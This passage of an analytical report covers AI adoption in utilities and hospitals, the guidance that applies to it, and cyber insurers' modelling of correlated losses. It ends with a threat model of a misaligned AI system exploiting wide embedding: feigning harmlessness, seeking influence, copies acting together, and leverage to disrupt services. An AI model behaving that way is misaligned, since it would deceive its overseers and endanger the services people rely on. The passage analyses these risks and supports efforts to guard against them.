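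*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. According to the paper, a model failure at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, but the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The likelihood of such an outage depends on what the operator lets AI do.

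### Office work, advice and direct control

In an operator's offices, AI drafts reports or searches records, and a mistake affects the equipment only if someone acts on it. In a control room, AI can analyse sensor readings and recommend a repair, which a person accepts or rejects. When AI has direct control, it adjusts a valve or a generator itself.

The computers that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American agencies and partners from six countries, includes a table of AI uses arranged by how close they are to the equipment. Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast or detect something specific, are typically used close to the equipment. Business systems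 are the typical place for large language models, which sometimes use data copied from the OT network. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how many operators have adopted any of them.

| | Electricity | Water | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Document search at a nuclear plant | Little public evidence | Draft notes, replies to patients and billing codes |
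| Advice | Warnings of equipment faults, forecasts of grid frequency | The same kinds of fault warning, but little evidence of how common they are | Predictions of patients' risks, in most hospitals |
| Direct control | Small predictive models in some local controllers | Possible with the same controllers | Little evidence that language models do this |

Evidence of AI use is weakest for the water sector. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the guidance on to water companies the day after the guidance was published. This shows that the sector's information-sharing body thought the guidance relevant, but it doesn't show that many water companies use AI.

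### Surveys of hospitals and utilities

Hospital surveys distinguish older predictive tools from generative AI, the kind that general-purpose models provide. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reported that 71 per cent of non-federal acute-care hospitals used predictive AI with their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. It left out hospitals that didn't know or didn't answer. The figure was 86 per cent for hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37 per cent for independent ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

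Generative AI was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that, of 2,174 hospitals surveyed in 2024, 31.5 per cent used it within their records system and another 24.7 per cent planned to within a year. If all of them kept to their plans, the share would have reached about 56 per cent. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that 80 per cent of health systems in a 2025 survey of finance leaders were exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI for billing. That figure includes health systems still considering a tool as well as those that rely on one.

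Electricity and water seem to have no comparable annual survey. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes utilities using AI to balance loads and detect unusual behaviour on the grid, but it is an opinion article and gives no count of them. The share of utilities that depend on a general-purpose model is therefore unknown. A survey question about "AI" alone wouldn't measure that share, because many utilities that answered yes would probably mean predictive tools.

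### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric runs Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. In November 2024 it announced what it called the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024). The start-up Atomic Canyon makes the tool, Neutron Enterprise.

Neutron is much narrower than a general-purpose model. Atomic Canyon worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and trained the software on 53 million pages of public documents from the US nuclear regulator, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It can then find passages close in meaning to a worker's question by comparing these numbers, even if the wording differs.

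PG&E chose to use Neutron, a document search tool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve changes that significantly affect a plant's licensed safety case, which a document search tool would not normally do. Neutron can't change anything in the reactor, and a PG&E executive described it to reporters as a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker", according to eWeek. It could still do harm indirectly, for example if it failed to find the current version of a maintenance procedure and a worker followed an old one.

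If Neutron stopped, workers would have to search the plant's databases themselves, which the executive said had taken about 15,000 hours a year. That is about 41 hours a day across the whole plant, which would be inconvenient but manageable if PG&E keeps the old databases and people remember how to use them. Neutron runs on eight Nvidia chips at the plant, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), so a cloud outage elsewhere would be less likely to stop it.

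Diablo Canyon may come to depend more on its AI document-search tool. *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI*, an unsigned online summary and a weak source, gives autumn 2025 as the end of the rollout to all 1,300 employees. Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the technology could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. Tamara Kneese, a critic quoted by eWeek, doubted that a plant would stop at one kind of task. A later use in operations would need its own review, because the evidence that document search is safe wouldn't apply to it.

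### Epic and the hospitals that use its records system

Epic, which sells electronic records systems, has 42 per cent of the hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a pipeline that brings language models such as GPT-4 into the records system. Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models to Epic through its Azure cloud. A hospital that uses a feature built on these models therefore depends on OpenAI, through both Epic and Microsoft.

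More than 85 per cent of Epic's customers use its AI, according to Epic's *Real results right now*. If those customers are typical of all Epic customers, about 36 per cent of the hospital market has at least one Epic AI tool (Epic's 42 per cent market share × 0.85). This is a rough estimate, because one customer may own many hospitals and "use" could mean a single feature in one department. Epic's tools may also run on different models, so one model's failure might stop only some of them.

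Epic builds the AI tools, and each health system chooses which to switch on. Penn State Health signed up for the full set and was deciding which to use from the first day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems begin activating Epic's new features*. Its managers, like those at Fenmoor Bank, are choosing only for their own organisation. Epic also wants hospitals to replace other companies' AI note-taking products with its own, which it developed with Microsoft, according to HealthLeaders' *Epic's grand AI gamble*. If they do, hospitals that now have different suppliers will share one.

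Epic's assistant for clinicians, Art, listens to a patient's visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. If a clinician misses an error in the draft, the error enters the record, where other clinicians may rely on it. TechTarget reports that more than 200 organisations use Epic's billing assistant, Penny. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* reported that Epic is also developing Factory, a system for building and running AI agents. These agents could take more steps between human checks.

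If the model behind Art's drafts stopped while the records system kept working, clinicians could write their own notes. But in a hospital where the tool saves each of 500 clinicians half an hour a day, this would add 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. The hospital might hire temporary staff, but not if hundreds of other hospitals needed them on the same day. Clinicians also have more patient messages to answer. Messages through online portals rose 153 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to HIT Consultant, and AI now drafts many of the replies.

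Other failures would be harder to notice. At The Christ Hospital in Ohio, Art looks for unexpected findings in radiology results and prompts staff to follow them up. Epic reports that the hospital detects 69 per cent of lung cancers early, compared with a national average of 46 per cent, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Art. If the tool missed more findings after an update, staff would have no unfinished note on the screen to warn them, and some patients would learn of their cancer months later.

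In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI tested it for accuracy and 79 per cent evaluated or monitored it after installation, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals can compare a predictive tool's forecasts with what happened, but free text generated by AI is harder to score.

### American guidance since 2024

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It divided responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The framework followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the order had also told the federal agency responsible for each sector to assess the risks of AI there. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Operators' legal duties under the framework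 did not change, because it had never been binding, but the programme behind it lost its mandate. A September 2026 SC Media commentary, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, still recommends following the framework.

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to test AI away from live equipment. Because language models can invent plausible information, the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They also want operators to send data from the OT network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network.

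Several recommendations address indirect dependence. Operators should ask vendors how their products use AI, who supplies the models and where they run, and should request a list of software components as part of this. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and vendors should disclose signs that their AI can give bad advice. Operators should also keep an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them. If every utility did this, each would know much more than Fenmoor knows about its five vendors. But the principles are voluntary, and none of them involves sending the inventories to anyone.

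NIST, the US standards agency, is working on more detailed guidance. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that the agency would write a "profile" applying its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to cover systems that fail safely or lose functions gradually, and to make the AI supply chain easier to see. NIST did not mention a draft when it updated its AI programme page at the end of September. In November it published the findings of a workshop on AI incidents, where participants stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models and third-party dependencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted contracts to cover incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities.

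### What a manual fallback requires

CISA and its partners advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual control. This would take work at Fenmoor Water, an invented company where an AI tool recommends how much chlorine to add to the water and a person at the treatment works approves each change.

The company would first have to decide what would make it stop using the tool. It could set a limit on how far the tool's recommended dose may differ from the old formula's, and check the water with sensors the tool doesn't use. It would need to keep the old formula up to date as the river changes, and write down who may switch the tool off and how. Whoever is on duty, including at night, has to be able to switch it off without calling the vendor.

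The company would also need enough people to operate manually. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees working 35 hours each. Suppose manual operation takes two people at a time, but the tool has let the company use one and cut its operators from ten to five. If the tool failed, those five would each have to work about 67 hours a week, which they might manage for a few days but not for a month.

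Those operators would also need practice, since the agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose manual skills. If the company kept all ten and each worked one manual shift every three months, two at a time, it would run without the tool for 20 shifts a year, which is less than 2 per cent of shifts at three a day. The drills would therefore cost little, and most of the expense would come from employing five people whom the tool appears to have made unnecessary.

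Even then, the fallback could have the same weakness as Fenmoor Bank's backup agent if the neighbouring company that lends operators or the laboratory that tests samples relies on the same model.

### European duties for safety components

The EU's AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory. From December 2027, it treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes AI intended only for cybersecurity.

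The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, document it, record its activity, and design it so that people can supervise it and stop it. The system must also withstand errors and attacks, for which the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans. An operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone competent to supervise the system, and monitor how it works. If the system may be dangerous, the operator must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

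The Act also generally requires a company that supplies an AI model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Providers must register systems of this kind nationally. A regulator could use a register to see which products exist, but not how many water companies use each one or could work without it.

Much of the AI that operators depend on falls outside the Act's category of safety components. Neutron, which searches documents, would probably not count. Neither would a tool that plans maintenance crews' work, although a utility might struggle to restore power after a storm without it. AI in hospitals can fall under medical-device law or other parts of the Act, depending on its purpose, but an assistant that drafts notes may not be high-risk.

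### Would existing safeguards contain a shared failure?

Operators can reasonably reply to these concerns that they have worked with unreliable equipment for decades and already guard against its failures. Plants often have a separate safety system that shuts down a process when a reading passes a fixed limit, whatever the main software recommends. Operators also keep operational technology (OT) apart from office networks and the internet, and a person approves important changes. The evidence on language models supports this reply about accidents, because the documented uses are mostly in offices.

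A safe shutdown still interrupts service. If one waterworks shuts down, its reservoirs and neighbouring waterworks may be able to supply the town. But if ten shut down on the same morning because their vendors' tools gave the same false warning, the region could run short of water even though every safety system worked correctly.

Keeping control systems on a separate network prevents an outside model from sending commands to a pump, but it doesn't stop staff from acting on the model's advice. A vendor can also change that advice by updating the model. The mandatory security rules for the North American grid require operators to record how important systems are configured and to authorise changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a model update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing anything in that record, so the utility may never review the update. Ampyx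 sells advice on these rules, but hosted models do change in this way. According to CISA and its partners, some operational technology devices with built-in AI also need an internet connection to work, which weakens the separation.

Staff may not notice that an AI tool has become less accurate if its output still looks normal. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, ten of which develop a fault each month. Its AI tool detects nine of the ten and raises false alarms for 2 per cent of the healthy pumps, about 20. Staff see 29 warnings, fewer than a third of them real. If an update cut the number of detected faults to five, staff would see 25 warnings and could easily mistake the drop for a quiet month. If 20 such utilities used the same tool, the update would raise their combined missed faults from 20 to 100 a month, but each utility would have only its own five to learn from.

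Infrastructure operators also depend on one another. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply these increasingly rely on AI. After a large blackout, a grid operator might want an AI tool to plan the order in which to restore power, but the tool's data centre could be running on backup generators, or the telephone network linking the operator to it could be down. The grid's own safety systems would not help, because they protect equipment on the grid.

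The reply is therefore strongest for direct control and for accidents at a single site. It is weaker for hospitals, where AI is part of the records system that clinicians use all day. It is weakest for the capacity that operators lose when many of them need the same people or suppliers at once.

### Who adds up the dependence

No sector body appears to count how many operators depend on each model. CISA and its partners leave inventories to the operators, and WaterISAC shares warnings and advice with water companies. The AI industry has no lead agency because the US government has not designated it as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed designating it and putting CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA would then be responsible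 for protecting AI developers, but it would still need information from hospitals and utilities to know who relies on those developers.

Among critical infrastructure sectors, health care comes closest to measuring how many operators depend on the same AI model. The American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) covers hospitals' records systems and use of AI, and researchers have used earlier rounds to compare AI adoption among customers of different records vendors. If the association also asked which model each tool uses and how long the hospital could work without the tool, it could estimate how many hospitals one model's failure would affect. To answer, hospitals would need Epic and other vendors to tell them which models their tools use.

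*Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* is the last formal report from ONC, the federal health-technology office, on how many hospitals have adopted electronic records. It also includes the vendors' market shares. The office considers adoption nearly complete, which is a sensible reason to stop counting the hospitals that have a records system. But the number of hospitals that share a vendor matters more now that the vendor also provides them with an AI model.

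## How cyber insurers estimate losses that strike many clients at once

Insurers have a financial reason to do the counting that sector bodies have mostly left undone. A cyber insurer covers losses from hacking and computer failures. If many of its clients depend on one supplier and that supplier fails, they may all claim at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the American Academy of Actuaries defines it as the likelihood that claims build up more than expected because many policies are exposed to the same event or related ones.

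An insurer can also act on what it finds by charging more, no longer accepting clients that use the same supplier, or buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers estimate these losses with catastrophe models, which they also use for storms and earthquakes. An insurer needs to know which suppliers its clients use to model a supplier's failure, just as it needs to know where their buildings are to model a storm. In *SPoF Intelligence*, CyberCube, which sells models to insurers, advertises a map of more than 55,000 "single points of failure" and over a billion dependencies on them.

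The modeller then defines events that could harm many clients, such as a cloud outage or a malicious software update. The modeller assigns each event a yearly probability and, if it interrupts clients' work, a range of possible durations. *Exploring Cyber Accumulation Risk* (Moody's, 2024) describes a model that simulates self-spreading malware and data theft, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

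Next, the model applies the terms of each policy. Many cyber policies have a waiting period, an initial part of an outage for which the insurer pays nothing. Suppose a client loses $50,000 for every hour its systems are down, and its policy has an eight-hour waiting period and a limit of $1 million. A six-hour outage produces no claim. A 20-hour outage produces a claim for 12 hours, or $600,000. A 48-hour outage costs the client $2.4 million, but the insurer pays only the $1 million limit.

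Finally, the computer simulates thousands of years, adds up all the claims in each one and ranks the years by total loss. In 10,000 simulated years, the 50th largest loss is roughly the 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded in any one year. UK and EU rules base the amount of capital an insurer needs on this level.

### A thousand policies and one provider

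Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies that each cover up to $1 million, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the number of claims a year has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three. A year with more than 19 claims would occur less than once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss is about $19 million.

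Suppose instead that 400 clients' risk comes wholly from one shared provider, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. If it fails, all 400 claim. The other 600 clients still claim independently. The expected loss is still $10 million (0.01 × $400 million + 600 × 0.01 × $1 million). But the provider fails in about two years out of every 200, so the 1-in-200-year loss is roughly the median loss in the years when it fails. That is about $406 million, from the 400 claims plus about six from the other clients.

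| | All claims independent | 400 clients share a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | About $10 million | About $6 million |
| 1-in-50-year loss | About $17 million | About $12 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | About $19 million | About $406 million |

In most years, the insurer with the shared provider would seem to have the better business. The provider has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without failing, and without a failure the insurer's claims would average $6 million a year. Each client faces the same risk in both columns, much as each of the ten organisations did in the beta-factor model.

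The shared provider also makes insurance more expensive. If investors want 8 per cent a year on the capital needed to cover the gap between the expected loss and the 1-in-200-year loss, that capital costs about $0.7 million a year in the first case and $32 million in the second. To pay for this and the expected claims, the insurer would have to charge about $11,000 a policy in the first case and $42,000 in the second, before its other costs.

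The insurer could instead cap its payout at $100,000 per client when a shared supplier fails. Its 1-in-200-year loss would fall to about $46 million, but its clients would bear the other $360 million. Or it could look for clients with different suppliers. If its 400 clients were split evenly between two providers that fail independently, the 1-in-200-year loss would be about $208 million.

### Estimates of the CrowdStrike claims

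The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gave modellers a real event to test their maps on. A list of CrowdStrike's customers would have missed some of the companies affected. S&P Global reported that CyberCube classified many of those customers as single points of failure, so their own customers were exposed too. Zywave, an insurance-data company, reported that some companies that did not use CrowdStrike lost service because their vendors used it.

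Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) compares several loss estimates. Guy Carpenter brokers reinsurance, CyberCube and Guidewire Cyence sell risk models, and Parametrix sells outage insurance, so all four had a commercial interest in the subject.

| Estimate by | Loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured losses |
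| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies, including CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured losses of the Fortune 500, except Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic losses, whether insured or not |

Estimates of insured losses run from $300 million to $1.5 billion. The firms disagree more than their overlapping ranges suggest. Parametrix counted only large American companies, yet both ends of its range are higher than Guy Carpenter's. Cyence's highest estimate of economic losses is well below the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone, so the two firms either counted different kinds of loss or disagreed considerably about the damage.

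Part of the uncertainty was about what policies would pay for. Parametrix, for instance, got its range by assuming that insurance would cover 10 to 20 per cent of losses, as Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn* explains. Some policies cover attacks but not accidental failures, and some do not cover failures at a supplier. Guy Carpenter put typical waiting periods at 4 to 12 hours. In the hospital study, most of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, so an eight-hour waiting period would have excluded most of those interruptions.

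Insurers coped well with the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter put annual cyber insurance premiums at $15.8 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024), so its estimate of insured losses equals between 2 and 6 per cent of a year's premiums. CyberCube considered the outage far less destructive than the events for which leading insurers hold capital, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Insurers' losses were small partly because their clients bore much of the cost themselves, which Parametrix's figures put at between $4.3 billion and $4.9 billion for the Fortune 500.

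### Scenarios for AI

Insurers have begun to list ways AI could produce claims. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, drew up scenarios for different kinds of policy. In one, an AI-controlled drinking-water system makes an error and people fall ill. In another, an airport's AI fails and travellers claim for cancelled trips. These scenarios help insurers see which policies might pay. But they start with a failure at one place, and an accumulation model would also need data on how many other waterworks or airports use the same AI.

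The association ran a survey on clients' ability to manage such risks. For an accident caused by a self-driving car, 64 per cent of responses were that testing was adequate in most cases, and 27 per cent were that it was inadequate. These are opinions about individual clients' precautions. Even if every client tested well, they could all miss a flaw that appears only after the developer updates a model they all use.

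Insurers at Lloyd's operate through groups called syndicates, and Lloyd's already requires every syndicate to estimate its losses from the same set of imagined disasters. Lloyd's monitors the total across its market, according to its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*. The compulsory list for 2026 includes earthquakes, storms, terrorism and cyber risks, but has no separate entry for the failure of an AI model. If Lloyd's added one, every syndicate would have to look for clients that depend on the same developer.

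CyberCube has gone further in describing how shared models could cause losses. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI events into six families, which range from copyright disputes to bad decisions by agents. The sixth covers failures in the AI supply chain, including a flawed model version, a poisoned data source and the withdrawal of a model. They assume that thousands of organisations already rely on a handful of models, and they use the suspension of Claude Fable 5 as their example. CyberCube published the framework in September 2026 (CyberCube, 2026) and stands to gain if insurers decide they need new risk models. The framework does not estimate how likely these events are or what they would cost.

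The large figures available come from scenarios about technology other than AI. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagined a cyber attack on several financial companies that could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. Beazley's *Systemic Cyber Insurance Industry Losses* describes a model of insured losses from malware that the insurer built with the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re. All three companies do business in cyber insurance.

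An older scenario is closer to a hidden flaw in an AI model. In Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe* (2014), an attack corrupts technology that many important companies share, so that it produces wrong results. A fund manager loses £440 million in less than an hour of trading, a bank writes off $1.75 billion because of an accounting error, and a utility spills sewage because its control system keeps valves open. Leader's Edge (2020) puts the lost output at between $4.5 trillion and $15 trillion over five years. That loss is to the whole economy, and insurers would not pay most of it. The estimate also depends on how long the corruption stays hidden and how widely companies use the technology, and nobody has established either for a flaw in an AI model.

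### Unstated cover, exclusions and new policies

Many older policies neither explicitly cover AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" AI cover. If Fenmoor's chatbot gave a customer bad advice, the bank might claim under a professional-liability policy written without chatbots in mind. Silent cover makes accumulation harder to estimate, because a single model failure could lead to claims under several kinds of policy from the same insurer. A catastrophe model that included only cyber policies would leave out the other claims.

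Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, trace it to the NotPetya malware of 2017, after which Lloyd's required insurers to state in property policies whether they covered cyber losses. Insurers are now making similar changes for AI, and many of these changes remove cover.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Depending on the form, they exclude bodily injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation. The wording quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* applies to any system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". Fenmoor Water's tool for recommending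 chlorine doses is a predictive model, but after a poisoning, an insurer might argue that a recommended dose is a response.

Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The exclusions would make little difference to claims for income lost in an outage, which usually fall under cyber policies. W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion, which applies to policies covering company directors and professional errors. Leung and colleagues compared public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats, and judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of the threats and the standard forms only three, though a broad reading of the standard forms could exclude many more.

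Excluding AI from a policy reduces what the insurer could lose, but the client depends on its AI model as much as before. The loss falls on the client or on the people it harms. The insurer also has less reason to find out which models its clients use.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its maximum to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC, a start-up, offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. A bank could use such a policy to pay for one agent's mistakes. But Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses when one model's failure affects many insurers' clients. Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, had similarly said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price a "systemic,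 correlated, aggregated risk".

Leung and colleagues considered other ways to pay for such a failure. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose value if a defined event occurs, such as a hurricane reaching a certain wind speed. A bond for AI failures might be triggered by an outage of a certain length. But a short outage on a busy day could cost more than a long one at a weekend, so the bond might pay out when losses were small or fail to pay out when they were large. A government could also promise to cover losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism. The researchers expected insurers to try less ambitious measures first, such as lower coverage limits for failures at a shared AI provider.

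### Where the estimates are weakest

None of the new AI products that Leung and colleagues examined had a published claims history. The cyber market has a similar problem with catastrophes. Reinsurance News quoted Turk of Lloyd's as saying that without historical catastrophe losses, assumptions about them are "widely open to interpretation".

Small differences in those assumptions can change the result enormously. In the example of the 1,000 policies, the 1-in-200-year loss is $406 million if the shared provider fails in 1 per cent of years. If it fails in 0.4 per cent of years, its failure is rarer than once in 200 years, and the figure falls to about $15 million, even though a failure would still produce 400 claims. Five years of experience wouldn't show which probability is right, because even a provider with a 20 per cent yearly chance of failure has about a one-in-three chance of lasting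 five years without one. Lloyd's avoids this difficulty with compulsory scenarios, in which each syndicate estimates what it would lose if the event happened.

The map of suppliers may also be incomplete. If the insurer has found only 100 of the 400 clients that depend on the provider and treats the others as independent, it would estimate a 1-in-200-year loss of about $109 million, roughly a quarter of the true figure. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. An insurer could ask clients in a questionnaire, but the answers might be wrong or soon out of date. Fenmoor, for instance, doesn't know that four of its products run on the same model. CyberCube suggests observing companies' systems more often from inside, with their consent. This would reveal more about a client's own connections, though an insurer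 would still need vendors' help to trace the models inside software the client buys.

Wrong answers are harder to insure than outages because there may be no clear event. Laux and colleagues point out that an AI system can cause harm while working exactly as designed. A change in the fraud agent's underlying model could cause about 500 additional mistakes before Fenmoor noticed. At $500 each, they would cost the bank $250,000. Suppose its policy covers such mistakes but leaves the first $50,000 of each event to the bank. The insurer would pay $200,000 if all the mistakes counted as one event, but nothing if each counted as a separate event. The bank and the insurer would also have to agree on when the event began, which might be difficult if the developer had not announced the change.

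Public records may capture such losses poorly. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared insurance products with 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the records contained no incidents of it. Drift may rarely cause serious harm, or companies may not notice or report it. Deepfake fraud, which victims usually discover when money disappears, was the most common type of recent incident, but only three products covered it.

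Even a perfect estimate of claims would leave out much of the damage. If ten banks' fraud agents all stopped working one morning, the banks' insurance might cover some of their lost income, but not the sales that shops lost because customers could not pay. Insurers would pay nothing for an outage shorter than every bank's waiting period, however much trouble it caused. An insurer therefore has good reason to estimate its share of the banks' losses, L, but little reason to estimate the wider damage, K.

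### Who can see insurers' maps

CyberCube sells its map to insurers, and an insurer's records of its clients' suppliers are normally confidential. Neither seems to be publicly available, so a hospital or regional bank could not use them to find out how many others depend on its AI supplier. A reinsurer that covers several insurers can identify more of these shared dependencies if the insurers give it details, but it is also exposed to more losses at once. If ten insurers each have 400 clients that depend on one provider, a reinsurer that covers all ten is exposed to losses from 4,000 clients.

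In November 2026 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reported on a simulated crisis involving 25 large insurers. The insurers kept the capital they needed but relied heavily on reinsurance and on support from their parent groups, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). That reliance on reinsurance is a reason for caution about a shared AI failure, because many insurers might turn to the same reinsurers at once. The PRA also identified weaknesses in insurers' cyber data, according to Hughes's *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (2026). An earlier test found that insurers were unsure how likely cloud outages were and that some cyber policies were ambiguous, according to Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response*.

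The Bank of England published the 2026 results only for the whole sector, although it had published individual results for life insurers the year before. The PRA could ask insurers how many clients they have linked to each AI model and the most they could have to pay if that model failed. The combined answers would give the PRA a partial map of shared dependence without any insurer showing its client list to a competitor. The map would still omit organisations that don't buy cyber insurance, and insurers that exclude AI-related losses might have little to report.

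## What wide embedding would give a misaligned AI system

Most of the failures that insurers model begin with an accident or a human attacker. Some researchers also worry about failures caused by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. (Financial regulators use "misaligned" more loosely, for output that breaks rules.) Such a system could do little on an isolated computer, but it could do much more if thousands of organisations had connected it to their work through separate purchases.

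The argument has six premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | How well supported |
|---|---|
| The model has a lasting aim that its developer did not intend | Conjecture, although experiments and incidents show misbehaviour in particular situations |
| One model family holds permissions in many important workflows | Observed for office work and advice; plausible for permissions that could stop a service |
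| Copies of the model share dispositions | Observed in experiments, as tendencies |
| Copies can act together | Observed among one developer's agents; conjecture for copies in separate organisations |
| Removing the model is costly, so operators hesitate | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Nobody sees the total | Observed in finance, government, infrastructure and insurance |

### Where the argument comes from

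*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early account of how a misaligned AI system could benefit from wide embedding. Training selects whatever behaviour scores well, and Christiano argued that a system seeking influence would score well because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Such a system would be useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. After that, it would have less reason to behave as intended. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. He also thought that the overall risk would be hard to measure and that reducing dependence on these systems would be expensive. If people handled small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that warned them of the larger risk.

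Christiano offered reasoning, not data, and said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect it to happen often is that influence is useful for many different aims. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it can convincingly pretend to. Much of the disagreement about misaligned AI is about which of these considerations is stronger.

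In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith broke the worry into a chain of premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability. One premise, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces it, is that some power-seeking by misaligned systems will scale "(in aggregate)" until humanity permanently loses power. On this view, no single system has to take charge, because the gains of many systems could add up.

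*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and that need weakens as AI takes over. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that don't. This pressure would help explain how a model could gain wide permissions even if many of its buyers had doubts.

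The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That objection applies less to the argument about embedding, since organisations could keep giving today's models more permissions even if progress stopped. But the models might then never become capable of the long deception that Christiano's version requires.

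### Three kinds of leverage

A widely embedded model could have power to disrupt, which is the ability to stop or damage a service. Fenmoor's fraud agent has some of this power because it can block payments. If it blocked them all, though, customers would complain within minutes and the bank would start looking for the cause.

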